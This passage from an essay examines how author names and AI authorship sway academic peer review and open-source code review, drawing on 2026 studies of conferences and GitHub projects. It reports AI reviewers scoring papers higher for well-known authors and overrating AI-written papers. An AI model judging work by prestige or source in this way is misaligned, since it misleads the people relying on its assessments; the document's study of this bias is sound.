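If g = 0.45, as in the ICLR tiers, and ρ = 0.38, as for the WSDM reviewers, someone who knows only the authors' institutions should expect a difference of 0.45 points. The expected difference falls to 0.28 after one review and 0.13 after four. If reviewers could judge quality perfectly, ρ would be 1 and the name would add no information to a review.

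AI reviewers don't appear to rely less on the author's name when they can read more of the paper. Zhao and colleagues gave their models either the abstract alone, the abstract and introduction, or the full main text. The average score gap between the well-known and the little-known author was 0.39, 0.32 and 0.32 points, respectively. Reading the whole paper instead of just the abstract and introduction should have reduced the effect of the name, unless the models learned nothing useful from the other pages. There was probably something useful to learn, since Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that Gemma 3's blind ratings tracked journal rank much better when it read half or all of a paper than when it read 1%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues also report 0.18 points for what should be the same setting as one of the 0.32 figures.

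The formula also implies that a name gets too much weight when several people adjust for it. Suppose each of four reviewers separately makes the adjustment that is right after one review. Their average then contains 0.28 points for prestige instead of 0.13. Each reviewer has also pulled the score towards the one expected from the institution, so differences in content count for less. Relative to the content, the name counts four times as much as it should, because it has been used four times. If an area chair sees the name and adjusts again, it is used a fifth time. If anyone uses the name at all, it should be one person at the end, working from blind reviews.

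### How an early advantage grows

Names can help a paper at several stages before and after review. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% of people invited to review the economics manuscript agreed when it carried Smith's name, compared with 28.5% when it carried Inoua's. At WSDM, reviewers who saw names were more likely to volunteer to review papers from top universities and companies.

Suppose a paper has to pass three stages, with a 50% chance at each, and a well-known name multiplies the odds of passing each stage by 1.5. The chance of passing each stage rises to 60%, and the chance of passing all three rises from 12.5% to 21.6%. An author with a well-known name would publish 73% more papers from the same work.

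Those publications then become part of the record that the next reviewer sees, and some of that record is luck. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at a leading machine-learning conference, then called NIPS, which suggested that a second committee would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers the first one accepted. If two equally good researchers submit their first papers and only one gets in, later reviewers who count the acceptance as evidence of ability will keep widening a gap that started by chance. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, and *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites work showing that early success in winning grants compounds similarly. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers published less at those where reviewers saw names, though the conferences may also have differed in other ways.

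AI reviewers could make this worse, because one model may review thousands of papers and favour the same universities every time, whereas human reviewers differ in whom they admire. Blind review should prevent this, and it is easy to remove names from what a model reads, but that isn't always enough. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers without being shown their names, and Howell and colleagues had to change the titles and abstracts to prevent it. A reviewing system that can search the web might also find a preprint with the names on it.

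### Discounting a review because an AI wrote it

Authors and area chairs can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a review because a model wrote it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes AI-text detectors, that AI wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews in full. Authors who suspect that a review is AI-generated are often right. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), authors had alleged that 58 reviews were AI-generated, and Pangram's detector classified 50 of them as entirely AI-written.

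Conferences have begun to set rules for AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a large AI conference, gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting. The organisers labelled these reviews as AI-written, did not let them give scores or recommendations, and did not let them replace human reviewers. ICLR 2025 used AI more narrowly, to comment on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

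Leaving out the score is sensible, because an area chair can check a specific criticism but can only trust or distrust a number. AI reviewers' scores have also predicted acceptance less well than human reviewers' scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* measured how often a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, using 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human and one AI review. The figure was 82% for human scores, 71% for AI scores and 88% for both together. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, human scores led by only about five points. But area chairs had read these reviews before deciding, and if they discounted reviews that looked AI-written, the AI scores would predict their decisions badly even if they measured quality well.

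*LLM-REVal* (2025) also gives some reason to distrust AI scores for AI-written papers. Its AI reviewers scored these papers higher than papers by people. In the 15 pairs where the AI-written paper scored furthest ahead, human judges preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. The AI reviewers were most likely to have scored the AI-written paper too high in these pairs, so the disagreement is probably smaller in others.

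In AAAI's survey, authors and committee members rated the AI's written reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor points. Respondents knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer, so the ratings reflect their attitudes to AI as well as the quality of the reviews.

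Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, but only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. They may have discounted the review because it was labeled as AI-written, or the concerns may have been too minor to matter. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting an error in the paper that only some reviews catch, then showing each review to some area chairs labeled as AI-written and to others labeled as human-written.

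An author can often check whether a criticism is right. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) summarises trials in which two 2026 conferences, STOC and ICML, offered feedback from a Google AI tool. Among authors with theory papers, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. They could check each reported gap against their own proof, so they didn't need to decide how far to trust the tool.

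## Code accepted or refused because of who submitted it

Software projects rarely hide authors' names from reviewers, though journals can. On GitHub, the main site for open-source software, anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, which shows the account it came from. Automated tests usually run first. Then the project's maintainers, who control its code, read the change, ask for corrections, and either merge it into the program or close the request.

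Maintainers have long used an author's record to decide how closely to review a change. Reading code takes time and tests cover only part of what can go wrong, while an author's history takes no effort to see. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what affects their initial trust in a human-written change. Of these, 77.9% chose the author's track record and 72.5% chose the author's familiarity with that part of the program.

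### When polish stops being a signal

New contributors have no track record, so maintainers used to look for signs of effort, such as tidy code and a clear description. Suppose half of all new contributors understand the change they are submitting. Of those who do, 80% submit something polished, compared with 10% of those who don't. The probability that a polished submission comes from someone who understands it is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. If AI tools raise those shares from 80% and 10% to 90% and 80%, the probability falls to about 0.53, barely above the 0.5 for new contributors as a whole.

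*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who could once tell from the mistakes in a patch what had confused its author. "Now these gaps are smeared by LLM," the mentor wrote.

cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports cut the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Maintainers who once read six reports to find a real flaw now had to read at least twenty. The project ended the six-year-old programme in January 2026. That removed the financial incentive for everyone, careful or careless, without requiring anyone to guess which reports an AI had written.

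To measure the wider effect, Afroz and colleagues compared the pull requests that 294 popular projects received in 2025 with a projection from the previous two years. The projects received about 520 more a week than projected, an increase of 6.8%. Among people who made only one submission to a project, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18.18% below the projection, a fall from about 50% to about 40%. For everyone else, it was 3.45% below.

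These estimates are rough. The merge rate for all contributors fell by only 1.06%, less than for either group, even though the mix of the two groups hardly changed. This can happen because the researchers fitted each projection separately. The study also had no comparison group without AI tools, and a lower merge rate could mean worse submissions, stricter maintainers or both.

### What reviewers say they do

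Rahman and colleagues also asked their 239 respondents, who came from 31 countries, matched questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9% reported less initial trust in the AI-written changes, 24.3% reported the same trust in both and 10.9% reported more trust in the AI-written ones. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code.

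One question described a code change with a part that was probably fine but that the reviewer couldn't verify in the time available. Of the respondents, 19.4% said they would withhold approval until someone resolved the doubt if the code was human-written, compared with 43.9% if it was AI-written. The share who would approve the change and note the doubt was 19.8% for human-written code and 5.5% for AI-written code.

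Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-written code (65.0%, against 52.1% for human-written code) but less likely to consider tests enough to approve it (23.8%, against 41.0%). This makes sense if the AI also wrote the tests. A model that has misunderstood the task may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and incorrect code could then pass.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, reports how willing respondents would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. The table gives the percentage who said they were likely or very likely to accept it.

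| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Added tests | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| Performance improvement | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The author matters most when a change only reorganises code. Tests may miss a small change in behaviour, so reviewers have to decide whether to believe the claim that the code still behaves the same way. For security-sensitive code, few respondents would accept anyone's change without more explanation.

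All of these answers are stated judgements. Respondents saw the question about human-written code first and the one about AI-written code next to it, which invites a contrast. They may also have been remembering AI-written changes that really were larger or worse. We therefore can't infer from the survey how a reviewer would treat the same code under a different label.

### What reviewers do

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, tested whether labelling a proposed code revision as coming from a person or an AI affects whether reviewers accept it. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one proposed revision in it, which was either correct or incorrect. The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but participants accepted more of the incorrect revisions when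 the code was complex.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the label. If half the participants saw each label and about half accepted the revision, chance alone could produce a gap of around 10 percentage points. The task also left out much of what the survey respondents cared about. A reviewer who accepts a small suggested revision doesn't have to consider whether its author will be available to fix it later. In the survey, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes.

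In May 2026, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues reported in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* on 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, the site's measure of popularity. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and only AI agents had reviewed another 23%. People had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

The comparison with human-written code doesn't support the conclusion that maintainers accept AI-written code without checking it. In projects that had both kinds, 71.1% of the AI agents' pull requests got a review, compared with 65.5% of people's. Human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of people's. The unreviewed changes were concentrated in the other projects, where about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no review. Some of those may belong to developers who run an agent on their own project and check its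 work without leaving a comment.

The review comments did differ. Of the comments people left on agents' pull requests, 25.9% were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. There is no sign in these records that maintainers take part in reviews more often when the author is an AI. This doesn't contradict the survey, since the records can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

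### Refusing a change because it looks like AI

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", "AI spam" or something similar. Contributors had disclosed using AI in 14% of them. Maintainers usually closed these requests within three days, and in most cases gave no reason for closing or marking them. The reasons they did give ranged from a program that no longer built to "looks AI to me".

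A maintainer who closes a pull request because it "looks AI" is judging it by a guess about its source, without even a label to go on. A failed build, by contrast, is the result of a check. Half of the marked requests added 33 lines or fewer, so many would have been quick to read. Nobody has reviewed them blind, so we don't know how many were sound.

The count doesn't measure how common such refusals are either. Only 76 of the projects had any marked requests, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total. If a maintainer closes an AI-written change without using one of the search terms, the refusal isn't counted.

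### Rules that apply before anyone reads the code

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found rules on AI contributions in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage or forbid them. The researchers count 51% as requiring disclosure, though that includes a project that only encourages it. A person must take part under 74% of the policies, typically by reviewing the code and taking responsibility for it.

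Contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must name any AI tool they used and say how much of the work it did. They must also be able to explain the change without AI help. Disclosure only labels the code's source, but the explanation requirement comes closer to a check on the code itself, because a maintainer can ask a question about the change and see whether the answer makes sense.

Disclosure only helps if people are honest, and a project that penalizes disclosure gives them a reason to hide their AI use. Suppose half of all submissions are AI-written and 14% of those are disclosed as such, the rate among the requests marked as slop. A submission without a disclosure then has a probability of 0.43/(0.43 + 0.5), or about 0.46, of being AI-written, so a missing disclosure tells the maintainer very little. Careful contributors probably disclose more often, but they would also lose the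 most if maintainers treated disclosure as a mark against them. The JavaScript project Deno tries to avoid this by requiring disclosure and promising no penalty for using AI. ClickHouse, a database, doesn't ask for disclosure because it considers AI a normal tool, like a code editor.

Some projects ban AI-written code. The file-sharing program copyparty describes itself as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". Mastodon, a social network, discourages AI-assisted contributions because it wants to preserve human interaction. If a project values human authorship for its own sake, or worries about who holds the copyright, it needs to know where the code came from, and testing the code can't tell it that. A ban meant to keep out bad code is harder to defend. It excludes good AI-written code from people who obey the rule, and people who ignore the rule are caught only if someone correctly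 guesses that they used AI.

A third approach is to let people contribute once a trusted member has vouched for them. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, built a system called Vouch to do this. Such an endorsement is what Goldman called an appraisal by a third party, and his warning about agreement applies to it. The endorsement is evidence only if the member would have refused to vouch for someone careless. It also concerns the person rather than the code, and a person who has submitted careful work may later submit AI output they haven't read.

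Maintainers seem wary of vouching systems. When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, 39% said they were likely to adopt verified identities or endorsements, compared with 63% for mandatory disclosure and 73% for stricter automated tests. In their pull request data, only about 25 of the roughly 520 extra requests a week in 2025 came from one-time contributors. The rest came from people who had submitted to the project more than once, so a vouching system might well have let many of them in.

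### What to look at first

These rules often combine decisions about which submissions to look at first, how hard to check them, and whether to accept them. Knowing the source is most useful for deciding which to look at first.

Suppose a maintainer has time to review 10 submissions, with 10 waiting from regular contributors and 30 from newcomers. In the maintainer's experience, 80% of the regulars' submissions and 40% of the newcomers' are worth merging. Reviewing 10 at random would yield five good changes on average, while reviewing the regulars' first would yield about eight. Mistakes are also easy to correct, because the maintainer can still read the remaining submissions later.

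But if the queue never clears, making newcomers wait amounts to refusing them. The maintainer also stops learning about them, so the 40% estimate goes out of date and no newcomer can build a record. Reserving two of the ten reviews for newcomers lowers the expected yield from 8 to 7.2, which seems a small sacrifice to avoid this.

Maintainers can also sort changes by test results instead of by source. In the survey, 66.5% said they wanted an AI-written change to pass its automated tests before they would review it, a condition anyone can meet by doing the work. By contrast, 13.4% said they reviewed AI-written changes last.

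### How hard to check

A change's source can also help a maintainer decide whether reviewing it would save more time than it takes. Suppose a thorough review takes one hour and finds every fault. One group of authors submits correct code 95% of the time and another 85% of the time. The table gives the value of reviewing a change, in hours saved.

| Hours lost if a faulty change gets in | Value of review, 95% group | Value of review, 85% group | Best policy |
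|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Skip the review for both |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Review only the 85% group |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | Review both |

The source changes the decision only in the middle row. The survey answers have a similar pattern, with the largest gap for reorganised code and smaller ones for cleanup and security. (Part of the small gap for security comes from the fact that 8.4% can't fall very far.)

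A project that uses the source this way needs to know the error rates, and "AI-written" is a crude category for measuring them. It groups an experienced maintainer who directs an agent and tests its output with a stranger who pastes in whatever a chatbot wrote. CodeRabbit, which makes AI review tools, reports that AI-generated pull requests contain 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones, but that average is a poor guide to either person's work. Respondents in the survey seem to have recognized this, since 57.5% named the expertise of the person prompting the AI as a reason to trust a change and only 32.3% named the tool's reputation.

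Accurately labeling code as AI-written can prompt useful checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which people searched and verified more, and found the task more demanding, when they knew that an AI had written the code. The study had only 28 participants, all students repairing short pieces of code.

The complexity of a change deserves at least as much attention as its author. Singh and colleagues found that reviewers let more wrong code through when the code was complex, regardless of its label. A maintainer who spends an extra hour on a simple AI-written fix and skims a colleague's complicated one may be spending that time on the wrong change.

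### Whether to accept

By the time a maintainer decides whether to merge a change, the code has been read and tested, so who wrote it should matter much less, and only because of problems those checks could have missed.

Suppose a review catches 80% of faulty changes and passes every sound one. If 5% of one group's changes and 15% of another's are faulty before review, about 1% and 3.4% of those that pass will be faulty. The second group's code is still more than three times as likely to be faulty, so a reviewer who can't resolve a doubt has some reason to be stricter with it. The 43.9% who would withhold approval from AI-written code therefore aren't necessarily prejudiced. But their reason would be the part of the code they couldn't verify, and testing that part could resolve the doubt for either group. The test has to be good, since even the tests in well-known coding benchmarks have rejected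 working programs and accepted incomplete ones.

The same reasoning applies to trusted authors. In the survey, 52.6% listed trusting the author's reasoning as one way they verified difficult human-written code. That may save time on a harmless change, but a practitioner quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that some people build realistic-looking GitHub profiles to attack projects later. Because a good record is especially useful to such attackers, reviewers should read security-sensitive code before merging it, even when they trust the author.

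Maintenance is another legitimate reason to consider who submitted the code. Merging a change commits the project to maintaining it, and even perfect code can be a burden if nobody understands it. Tests can't show whether the contributor will answer questions and fix problems later, but maintainers can ask, and can consider how the person has behaved so far. Knowing that an AI wrote the code doesn't answer the question, because the person who submitted it may still understand it.

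### The cost to competent newcomers

In the example, a project that closes all 30 submissions from newcomers saves its maintainers from reading 18 bad ones but loses 12 good ones. The 12 contributors did competent work and were refused because of what other newcomers tend to submit. The project won't notice the loss because nobody reads the closed submissions, but it could estimate the loss by reviewing a random sample of them.

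A project that turns newcomers away loses little code in the short term. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular projects but wrote only 1.73% of the commits, or recorded changes. The project loses more by driving away people who would have come back. In another study they cite, about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had been turned down said the rejection had demotivated them or put them off contributing again. Maintainers start out as newcomers, so a project that stops admitting newcomers will eventually run out of people to review its code.

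If a newcomer's pull request looked like careless AI output, 55.6% of survey respondents would ask the person to show that they understood it, while 12.6% would close it if the output seemed unmodified. When asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible, 82.4% gave high importance to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. A competent newcomer can respond professionally and show evidence of testing on their first day, whereas a track record or an endorsement takes time and contacts.

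Newcomers still have to show that they understand their code, which takes effort that maintainers don't ask of regulars. This signal may not stay reliable for long, because a chatbot can draft a courteous reply to a reviewer as easily as it can write a polished description. Evidence that the maintainer can rerun should stay reliable for longer. For example, a newcomer who fixes a bug can include a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The maintainer has to read the test to make sure it captures the bug, but can then run it on both versions without knowing who wrote it.
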